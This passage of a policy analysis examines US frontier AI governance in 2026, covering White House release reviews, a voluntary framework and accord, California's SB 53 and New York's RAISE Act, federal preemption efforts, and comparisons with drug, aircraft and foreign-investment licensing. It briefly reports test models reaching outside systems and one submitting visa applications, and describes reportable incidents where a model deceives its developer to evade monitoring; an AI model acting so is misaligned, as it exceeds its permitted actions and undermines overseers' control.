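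Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent officials a list. The trade publication PYMNTS reported that the administration had approved them, and the consultancy Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) said the federal government had vetted them. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch". If these reports are right, officials decided who could use the model first and when everyone else could use it.

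The public release was reportedly approved 12 days after the preview, a short delay. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, objected more to the lack of preparation and clear criteria than to the delay. He told Politico, in remarks reproduced by PYMNTS, that the government had not hired the experts it needed and now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve.

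OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, although the order did not oblige it to. A one-day shutdown of a product already in use probably harms a developer more than a one-day launch delay. Suppose it does three times as much harm. An 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's would then be as harmful as a 54-day delay, and a developer would accept a 12-day delay to avoid any risk of such a shutdown above 12/54, or about 22%. On 26 June the threat would have looked worse than this, because the Anthropic order still had no end date.

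The Center for American Progress treats it as certain that OpenAI took note of what happened to Anthropic. That is very plausible, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence. OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns about hacking, or wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested on 16 June that the Fable 5 ban might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. The GPT-5.6 launch ten days later made that more likely, since this time officials got a restriction without issuing an order.

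### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework and would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official did not describe its contents. The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News covered it again on 10 September, or by mid-October.

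The White House denies that it approves releases and says it cooperates with developers. In September, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, argues that this amounts to licensing, whatever the order calls it. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but he says the administration now sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who can have it early and determines when the company may release it to the public.

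A true licensing law would have made it illegal for OpenAI to launch without approval. The June order did not, so the White House is right about the legal form. Conner more accurately describes how the system worked in June and July, when one developer lost its models for 18 days and another waited for officials before its public launch. But his evidence comes mainly from these two cases. They show that the administration can delay a release, but they do not establish that every new frontier model needs its consent.

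A formal licence could be better for a developer than an informal request. The developer would have a document to rely on and might be able to challenge a refusal in court. If it agrees to a request by telephone, there may be no official decision for a judge to review, and officials who informally approve a release can still change their minds.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists questions that developers and the public cannot answer while the framework stays secret. One is which models the framework covers. A developer that doesn't know this can't tell whether to schedule a government review, or whether a small update to an existing model would need another review.

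Conner also asks who has access to the framework. Companies that have seen it can plan their tests and launch dates around it. A start-up that hasn't seen it might learn the requirements only when officials contact it, and customers abroad can't judge how long they will wait for a new model.

He also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Levi and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models before release, with developers' voluntary cooperation. If the American framework forbids such sharing, Britain would have to rely on the US government's judgement of models that British hospitals and banks will use. Otherwise, developers could give both governments access at the same time and avoid two consecutive delays.

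Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic one, or that holds back one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family has invested. He does not claim that either has happened. He accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and put prior approval into law.

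### The federal testing centre

The Commerce Department has its own technical evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to the companies' major new models before and after release. These agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

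The June order does not mention the centre. It makes the director of NIST one of several officials the agencies consult, and has the NSA decide which models qualify. There is also a concern that the White House asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, which the order does not provide for. A president's advisers have good reason to want quick technical advice when a powerful model is about to launch. But informal reports might leave no record that a developer or court could examine, and testers may find it harder to give an unwelcome result to the people who decide how to respond.

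In the Fable 5 dispute, the government and Anthropic both cited the centre's work to support their positions. A dated report from the centre, with any sensitive details removed, could have shown whether the order followed from its findings. Such reports would also help the government, because companies and allies would have more reason to trust a restriction if they could see that evaluators had recommended it before politicians acted.

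### The accord on "super intelligence"

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to change their vocabulary but gives developers no new duties. The new term could cause some confusion, since researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

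Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign. Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects the accord's language on unintended hacking to these incidents.

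Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from everyone involved. The accord covers more dangers than the June order because companies have to consider biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. But the government does not test the models itself or decide whether a company has kept its commitments.

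Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as formalised self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord refers vaguely to possible future laws or regulations, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, by contrast, presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

Trump then announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, on 4 October, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their models, Gold reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). It made this demand after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications.

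The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". A company can't be sure how to comply unless it knows which incidents count and how soon it must report them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the officials planned to set up a reporting system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. If the system comes with clear definitions and deadlines, it could make the demand much more predictable.

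On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force would commission a study from the president's science advisers. The study would cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and control of models and accountability for them. Stan adds that, according to the White House, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

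The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House published commitments from the six companies. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The December list names SpaceX in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
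| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The accord carries no penalties for missing these dates (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline to finish. They can also start a month before the internal standards are due. Since each company may write its own minimum standards, two companies could pass their audits by meeting very different requirements. The commitment to the board meeting is weaker still, because the companies have only promised to aim for it.

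The dates are still an improvement. By February, outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether its board committee has met, and an unexplained failure would be embarrassing. Customers could also write the commitments into their contracts, which would give them a remedy that the accord does not. This would mostly help large buyers, since a small company can rarely negotiate terms with a frontier developer.

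### Speed and flexibility against secrecy and discretion

The administration finished the framework only about two months after the June order, and it can change the classified test as models improve without waiting for Congress. A fixed threshold in a statute would be harder to keep current. Informal cooperation can also be less disruptive than a formal prohibition. OpenAI let its trusted partners keep using its model while it negotiated a wider launch, whereas the first export-control letter led Anthropic to cut off all users.

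There are good reasons to keep part of the system secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, it might reveal weaknesses in real systems, and developers could train their models to do well on safety checks without making them safer in general. These reasons apply to the test questions and some of the results, but not to the length of the partner phase, the rules for choosing partners or the procedure for a developer that disagrees. The government could publish these while keeping the test classified, and it could give developers old test questions for practice.

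More openness would reduce officials' freedom to improvise, and that freedom is useful when a model has an unexpected ability. They could keep a time-limited emergency power for such cases if they gave the developer written reasons. Without limits like these, any launch could turn into a negotiation of unknown length. Stratfor warned in June that such restrictions on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A 12-day delay is weak evidence of that, but foreign customers have to consider how long the next delay might be and whether they will be among the trusted partners.

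The system also gives the government less dependable control than it appears to. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to participate, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short to find the danger. It also said that collecting sensitive details about many frontier models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target. The administration can press a reluctant developer with an export-control letter, but no court has tested the legal theory behind that power.

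Companies also cannot assume that the scheme will outlast the current president, because a successor could rescind the June order immediately on taking office. Trump rescinded Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

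## State laws in California and New York, and attempts to override them

The federal review scheme rests on executive orders, but California and New York have put duties for frontier developers into statute. Both laws set out definitions, deadlines and penalties, so a developer can work out most of what it has to do from the text. The laws rely mainly on disclosure, and neither lets officials block a model they consider dangerous. The Trump administration and some members of Congress want federal law to preempt, or override, state AI laws. No federal statute had done so by the end of November 2026, but the attempts leave developers unsure how long the state rules will last.

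### What both laws require

In September 2025, California's governor signed the first of these laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed those changes in March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53 word for word.

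Both laws set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the threshold if its developer used another 3 × 10^25 to improve it. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. A company that only fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model probably is not covered, because the definition is based on the computing power the company itself uses.

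Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company can therefore know each January whether it counts as large for that year.

A large developer's main duty is to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators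 and protects unreleased weights from theft.

Each developer chooses the commitments in its framework, and California or New York can seek a fine if the developer breaks them. This makes the rules very predictable for developers. It gives the states less control, because a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments in the report. Developers can meet this requirement with the system cards they already publish to describe a model's tests and limits. Nobody has to approve the report, so a launch doesn't have to wait for officials the way OpenAI's did in June.

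Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: injury or death after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

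This is much clearer than the Super Intelligence Force's demand that companies report rogue behaviour, but it is also narrower. The visa applications that an Anthropic test model submitted would probably not have to be reported, because they injured nobody. The narrower scope spares developers from reporting every malfunction, but officials may hear little about the failures that come before a disaster. The public will hear even less, because people cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, CalMatters (2025) reported, although the state must produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

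### Where a developer must do different things

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Authority that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred |
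| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |
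| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

If a developer learns enough on 1 March to believe that an incident has occurred, and confirms it on 10 March, its report to New York is due by 4 March. Its report to California is due by 16 March if it "discovered" the incident when it suspected it, or by 25 March if it "discovered" the incident when it confirmed it. SB 53 does not specify which applies. The developer can avoid this uncertainty by sending one report to both states by 4 March, because both ask for the same four pieces of information.

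New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the Act does not expressly allow the office to refuse it because a model is unsafe, so the requirement is a filing duty rather than a licence. The penalty is $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing.

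The states also differ in how easily their rules can change. New York's office can write regulations and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so developers may face requirements that aren't in the statute. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether a company could tell before training begins that the law would cover it. The legislature would have to pass any change, which gives developers more warning.

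### Following a federal standard instead

A clause in SB 53 could spare developers from reporting the same incident under both state and federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If a developer then tells the office that it will follow the federal standard, meeting that standard counts as complying with California's incident-reporting rules, and failing to meet it violates state law.

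In this way, California could enforce guidance that is voluntary at the federal level. It would also keep its authority if the federal government later relaxed the standard, because the office must withdraw a designation that no longer meets the conditions. The Super Intelligence Force's planned reporting system might qualify if its definitions and deadlines were strict enough.

The clause covers only incident reporting. A developer that used it would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and send California its summaries of internal risks. The office also has no duty to designate anything, so a developer can't plan on using the clause until a regulation exists.

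New York's version requires the developer to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so its officials might not learn of incidents that developers report only to federal authorities. New York's version is better because it keeps the state informed and adds little work for the developer.

A federal standard might qualify in one state but not the other. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that a draft bill released in June 2026 would have given developers 15 days to report an incident. If a federal standard used that deadline and left state law in force, California could accept it, but it would not meet New York's much shorter deadline of 72 hours.

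### Attempts at preemption

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). By November, Republican lawmakers were promoting new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose sole job was to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

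The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an order to federal officials does not repeal a state statute. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and developers had to comply with it.

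The administration could still influence what states passed next. A Republican's frontier AI bill died in the Utah Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on a policy statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws such as Colorado's. EPIC responded that the commission had no power to override state laws either.

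Only Congress could settle the matter nationally, and its proposals have become narrower. The June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, came from a bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", a term the bill did not distinguish from preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could preempt all three.

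Under the same draft, the powers of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body overseeing developers, would have expired three years after enactment. The center could therefore have lost its authority just as the states regained theirs. A developer signing a five-year contract on the day the bill passed would have known the rules for only the first three years.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this as limiting preemption to the functions the federal law would take over. The word "new" could mean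 that state laws already in force would survive, though the sponsors' aim of a uniform national standard suggests otherwise.

On 19 November Trahan proposed a revised version, which would also create a federal regulator. The revision uses "floor preemption", meaning that federal rules would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, so the revision now has better prospects there than the June draft's override.

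### No ruling from Colorado

The administration's first lawsuit against a state AI law concerned Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems. xAI had sued, arguing among other things that the law was too vague and burdened trade between states. The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling companies to discriminate.

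Three days later the court paused the case at the request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that companies could not be investigated under the law for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on whether to block it. On 14 May, before any ruling, the governor signed a weaker replacement based on notifying the people affected, so the court never decided how far a state can go in regulating AI.

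xAI lost an early round in California, where a court refused to suspend a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. The company appealed. In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. These laws regulate different matters from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so even a clear ruling on one of them might say little about the duty to publish a safety framework. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the administration's campaign would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

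### Would one national rule be more predictable?

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations and give developers "clear rules of the road". The concern is reasonable because a developer usually offers the same model across the country. If every state set its own compute threshold and definition of an incident, a company planning a long training run would have to predict the decisions of 50 legislatures. Its lawyers would have to check each state's definition even when the reports were nearly identical.

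So far California and New York have reduced this problem. New York rewrote its law to follow California's without a federal order, and a developer that meets New York's shorter reporting deadline will normally meet California's too. The argument against a patchwork of state laws would be stronger if one state required something that another prohibited. It applies better to future rules than to these two laws, since nothing obliges New York to stay aligned with California when it writes its regulations.

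Both legislatures found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published frameworks, so complying mostly adds the work of checking, reporting and keeping documents up to date for those companies. New York also charges developers for running its office, but the Act sets neither an amount nor a cap. If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers shared it equally, each would pay $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. Developers would also have to pay for legal advice and staff time.

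A uniform federal law would save developers money only if complying with it cost less than complying with the state laws it replaced, and it could easily cost more. The June draft would have required large developers to pay for private audits twice a year, which neither California nor New York requires. NetChoice, a technology industry group that generally supported the bill, objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

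Critics of preemption also argue that it can remove existing rules without settling what will replace them. This applies most clearly to the 2025 moratorium, under which developers would have known that states could not enforce most AI laws, but not what Congress might require later or when. Courts could still have heard negligence claims under general law, and a developer might have learned only from a judgment what precautions it should have taken.

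The June draft did include federal duties, so critics focused on how strong those duties were and how long they would last. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that the bill would stop states from responding to new harms. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked for a strong federal floor that states could exceed.

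A federal floor would guarantee some protection everywhere, but it would give up much of the uniformity that developers want. It could also be hard to apply. If federal law required reports of near misses within 15 days, and a state required reports only of actual injuries but within 72 hours, it would be unclear which rule was more protective. Developers might have to follow both until a court decided. Congress could shorten the wait by naming an official who must compare the rules by a fixed deadline, with a right of appeal.

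## Licensing of aircraft, medical products and foreign investment

Neither California nor New York can refuse to let a developer launch a model. Federal authorities have long had similar powers in other fields. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify the design of an airliner, and the president can stop a foreign company from buying an American one. Companies still invest heavily in these fields, partly because they know roughly what the authority will ask for or how long its decision will take.

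### Medicines and the review clock

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States sends the FDA the results of its clinical trials and details of how it makes the drug. In the late 1980s the median review took 29 months, according to BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association, and more than 70% of new medicines went on sale abroad first. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which lets the FDA charge companies fees to pay for reviews. In return the agency commits to review goals, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years.

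For a wholly new drug, the clock starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The FDA then aims to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months. For priority applications, which cover drugs that could greatly improve treatment, the goal is 6 months. A company can therefore expect an answer about 12 or 8 months after it applies. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* gives these results for submissions from the 2024 financial year:

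| Submission | Goal | Decided on time |
|---|---|---|
| New drug, priority | 6 months after the 60-day check | 38 of 40 |
| New drug, standard | 10 months after the 60-day check | 27 of 29 |
| Resubmission after a refusal, minor changes | 2 months | 5 of 6 |
| Resubmission after a refusal, larger changes | 6 months | 46 of 47 |
| Manufacturing change that needs approval first | 4 months | 1,363 of 1,411 |
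| Other manufacturing change | 6 months | 1,759 of 1,796 |

The FDA's goal is to reach a decision, which can be a refusal. If it refuses an application, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can correct them and apply again. The FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications from 2024 in the first round.

If the FDA misses a review goal, the medicine is not approved automatically and the company has to keep waiting. The agency faces political pressure to meet its goals because it must report its results to Congress, with plans to correct any failures, and negotiate with the same companies again. Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, reported that the proposed goals for new drugs in 2028 to 2032 are the same as today's, so a company starting a trial now can estimate how long its review will take.

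Companies can also lower the risk of refusal before they apply. The FDA assesses the design of a planned trial within 45 days of a request, which can save a company years of work on a study that could never support approval. A company that disagrees with the reviewers can appeal to more senior officials, who aim to respond within 30 days.

The median time to approval is now about 8 months for priority drugs and 12 for standard ones, down from 29 months, though the older figure measures something slightly different. The review deadlines explain only part of this fall, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. The Mercatus Center's *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act* found that a similar law combining fees and deadlines for medical devices failed to reduce review times.

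### Aircraft certification in the US and Europe

A type certificate confirms that the design of an aircraft meets the safety rules. The manufacturer and the authority first settle which rules apply. In the United States, these are normally those in force on the application date, and for a large airliner they stay fixed for five years. If the design has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then demonstrates compliance through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. The manufacturer knows what it has to prove, although it has no guaranteed decision date.

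An American aircraft certificate is not automatically valid in Europe. Under an agreement in force since May 2011, the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) try to avoid repeating each other's work. EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* describes three routes. Some approvals by one authority are valid in the other's territory without further steps. For others, the second authority issues its own approval but does no technical review. For the rest, the second authority draws up a work plan and bases the depth of its review on the risk. EASA also lists the subjects it pays special attention to and the significant differences between the two sets of standards, so a manufacturer can tell where the second review will be hardest. The FAA's text of the agreement also allows a joint certification process.

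AviTrader (2017) reported that the FAA and EASA agreed in September 2017 to accept more of each other's approvals without technical involvement. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's staff, and EASA had relied heavily on the FAA.

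The FAA had certified the MAX before the 2017 change, so the new procedures did not cause the failure. But the crashes showed that when one authority accepts another's certificate, it also accepts any mistakes behind it. EASA grounded the MAX a day before the FAA did, then did its own review of the redesigned aircraft. It cleared the MAX in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, with some additional requirements.

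The agreement survived this strain because it had always let each authority re-examine products. They have since kept working to reduce duplicate reviews where the risk is low, and EASA published new documents on low-risk products in March 2026. Any scheme for certifying national AI regulators would need the same freedom to re-examine and suspend products.

### Foreign investment: fixed periods, open criteria

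The Treasury Secretary chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), whose nine senior officials review foreign investments for risks to national security. Most investors can legally complete a deal without telling CFIUS, so it is not quite a licensing authority. But it can review such a deal at any later time, and the president can order the investor to sell.

If investors file and CFIUS clears the deal, neither CFIUS nor the president will reopen the case except in special circumstances, such as when the parties gave false information or seriously broke an agreement to reduce the risk. Lutnick's withdrawal letter gave Anthropic no such protection.

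CFIUS has 45 days to review a full notice. It can take another 45 to investigate, and 15 more in extraordinary circumstances, after which the president has 15 days to decide. The process can therefore take up to 120 days. An investor who expects no objections can file a short declaration instead, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. In 2025 it cleared 66% of declarations and asked for a full notice in another 26%.

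In practice, investors wait longer than these periods suggest. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* tells clients to allow 3.5 to 5 months for a full notice, because the legal period starts only after CFIUS has looked at a draft and accepted the filing. The period also restarts if investors withdraw a notice and refile it. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), investors withdrew 58 notices during an investigation in 2025, mostly after CFIUS had told them the deal posed a risk, and refiled most of them. Refiling gives both sides more time to negotiate conditions, but it makes the closing date hard to predict from the legal deadline.

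When Congress failed to pass funding in 2025, CFIUS had to suspend its deadlines for a total of more than 120 days. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes a new backlog to another shutdown, from February to April 2026. An AI law that also suspended deadlines during shutdowns could delay a launch because of an unrelated budget dispute.

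Investors know much less about how CFIUS will decide than about when. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) calls the statute's list of factors illustrative, so officials can consider others. To block a deal, the president needs credible evidence that the investor might threaten national security, and must find that no other law deals with the risk adequately. Presidents have prohibited only 11 deals. Joe Biden prohibited one of these, the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, but Donald Trump then allowed it, with an agreement that gives the government some rights in the company.

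Courts do not review the president's decision itself, as PolicyRisk notes, but they can review the procedure. The president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell four wind farms. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A similar right would have helped Anthropic in June.

### Published guidelines and the wait for a medical device

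CFIUS has fixed review periods but open criteria. Research on medical devices suggests that open criteria can lengthen a review. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first device of a new kind spends 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than later ones.

An earlier version of the study, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), covers 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, submitted for approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into product codes by design and function, and the sample includes 249 of these codes. Stern compared the first device in each code with the first one submitted after that device's approval, controlling for the year, the medical specialty, any priority status and the maker's previous approvals. For drugs, whose application requirements are much more standardised, Stern found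 the reverse pattern, with the first drug for a disease approved slightly faster.

One possible explanation is that reviewers need time to understand new technology. To test this, Stern grouped heart devices that work in the same way but have different codes. Even when the FDA had already approved a device with the same basic technology, a pioneer in a new code waited about 5 to 7 months longer. Being the first of its technological type added no statistically significant delay.

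Stern then looked at four sets of guidelines for heart devices that the FDA published between 2008 and 2010, which set out what an application should contain and how reviewers would assess it. For drug-releasing stents, the average approval time fell from 15.4 months to 8.8 after publication. Stern also matched devices covered by guidelines with similar devices that had none, and estimated that the guidelines cut approval times by 6.1 months, or 41%.

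That estimate is less certain than the 7.2-month delay, because only 15 applications came after the guidelines. Approval times might also have fallen without the guidelines if the FDA published them after its reviewers had learned how to assess a device. The data include only approved devices, so they can't show whether clearer criteria changed the number of refusals or abandoned projects. Still, the findings are consistent with each other, and a developer works faster if it knows which tests to run.

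### How well the comparison fits AI

Regulators of frontier AI would start without settled tests. A drug trial can count how many patients recover, but experts don't agree on how to show that an AI model is safe enough to release. Stern's study suggests that even provisional guidelines on what to submit could save time. However, the FDA could draw on its experience of clearing four drug-releasing stents when it published guidelines for them in 2008, six years after the first maker applied in 2002. If an AI regulator waited that long, the models its guidelines covered would no longer be in use. It would have to publish early and revise often, perhaps judging each application by the rules in force on the date it was filed, as the FAA does, so that revisions would not affect reviews already under way.

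Developers also update models after release, by retraining them, changing their safeguards or connecting them to new tools. Reviewing every update in full would be unworkable, but regulators could partly follow the approach used for medicines. The FDA receives more than 3,000 manufacturing changes a year and requires advance approval for only some of them. An AI licence could similarly let developers correct ordinary errors freely but require approval before they removed a safeguard or gave a model much more autonomy. This line would be harder to draw for AI, because a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not expect.

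When a licensed product proves dangerous, authorities must be able to withdraw it. They could ground the 737 MAX within days because airlines knew where every aircraft was. Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The case for review before release is much stronger for open weights than for a hosted service, where a regulator could allow a limited launch and watch for problems.

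With so few applicants, a regulator could assign a whole team to each of the ten to twenty models that Erben and colleagues would cover. But it would learn from fewer cases than CFIUS, which reviewed 347 filings in 2025, and nearly every application would be a pioneer in Stern's sense. If the regulator were funded by fees, it would also depend on a handful of companies, any one of which could threaten its budget by leaving the market.

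The most obvious mismatch is speed. Competitors could make a model obsolete before the end of a 12-month review like that for a standard drug. A 45-day review, like CFIUS's first period, would do less harm. The computing power needed to match a model would fall by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.7 in that time, according to estimates in *The Closing Window*. But if a model leads the market for six months, a 45-day review would still use up a quarter of its lead. By comparison, the extra wait for a pioneering medical device takes up 16 to 21% of its period without a rival.

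A short review deadline needs a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would let the hardest cases through unexamined, while automatic refusal would give officials no reason to hurry. A reasonable compromise would let the developer release the model to a limited group of vetted users while the regulator explained in writing what it still needed. The developer would earn some revenue, and the state could still refuse a general launch.

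### The case for licensing frontier AI

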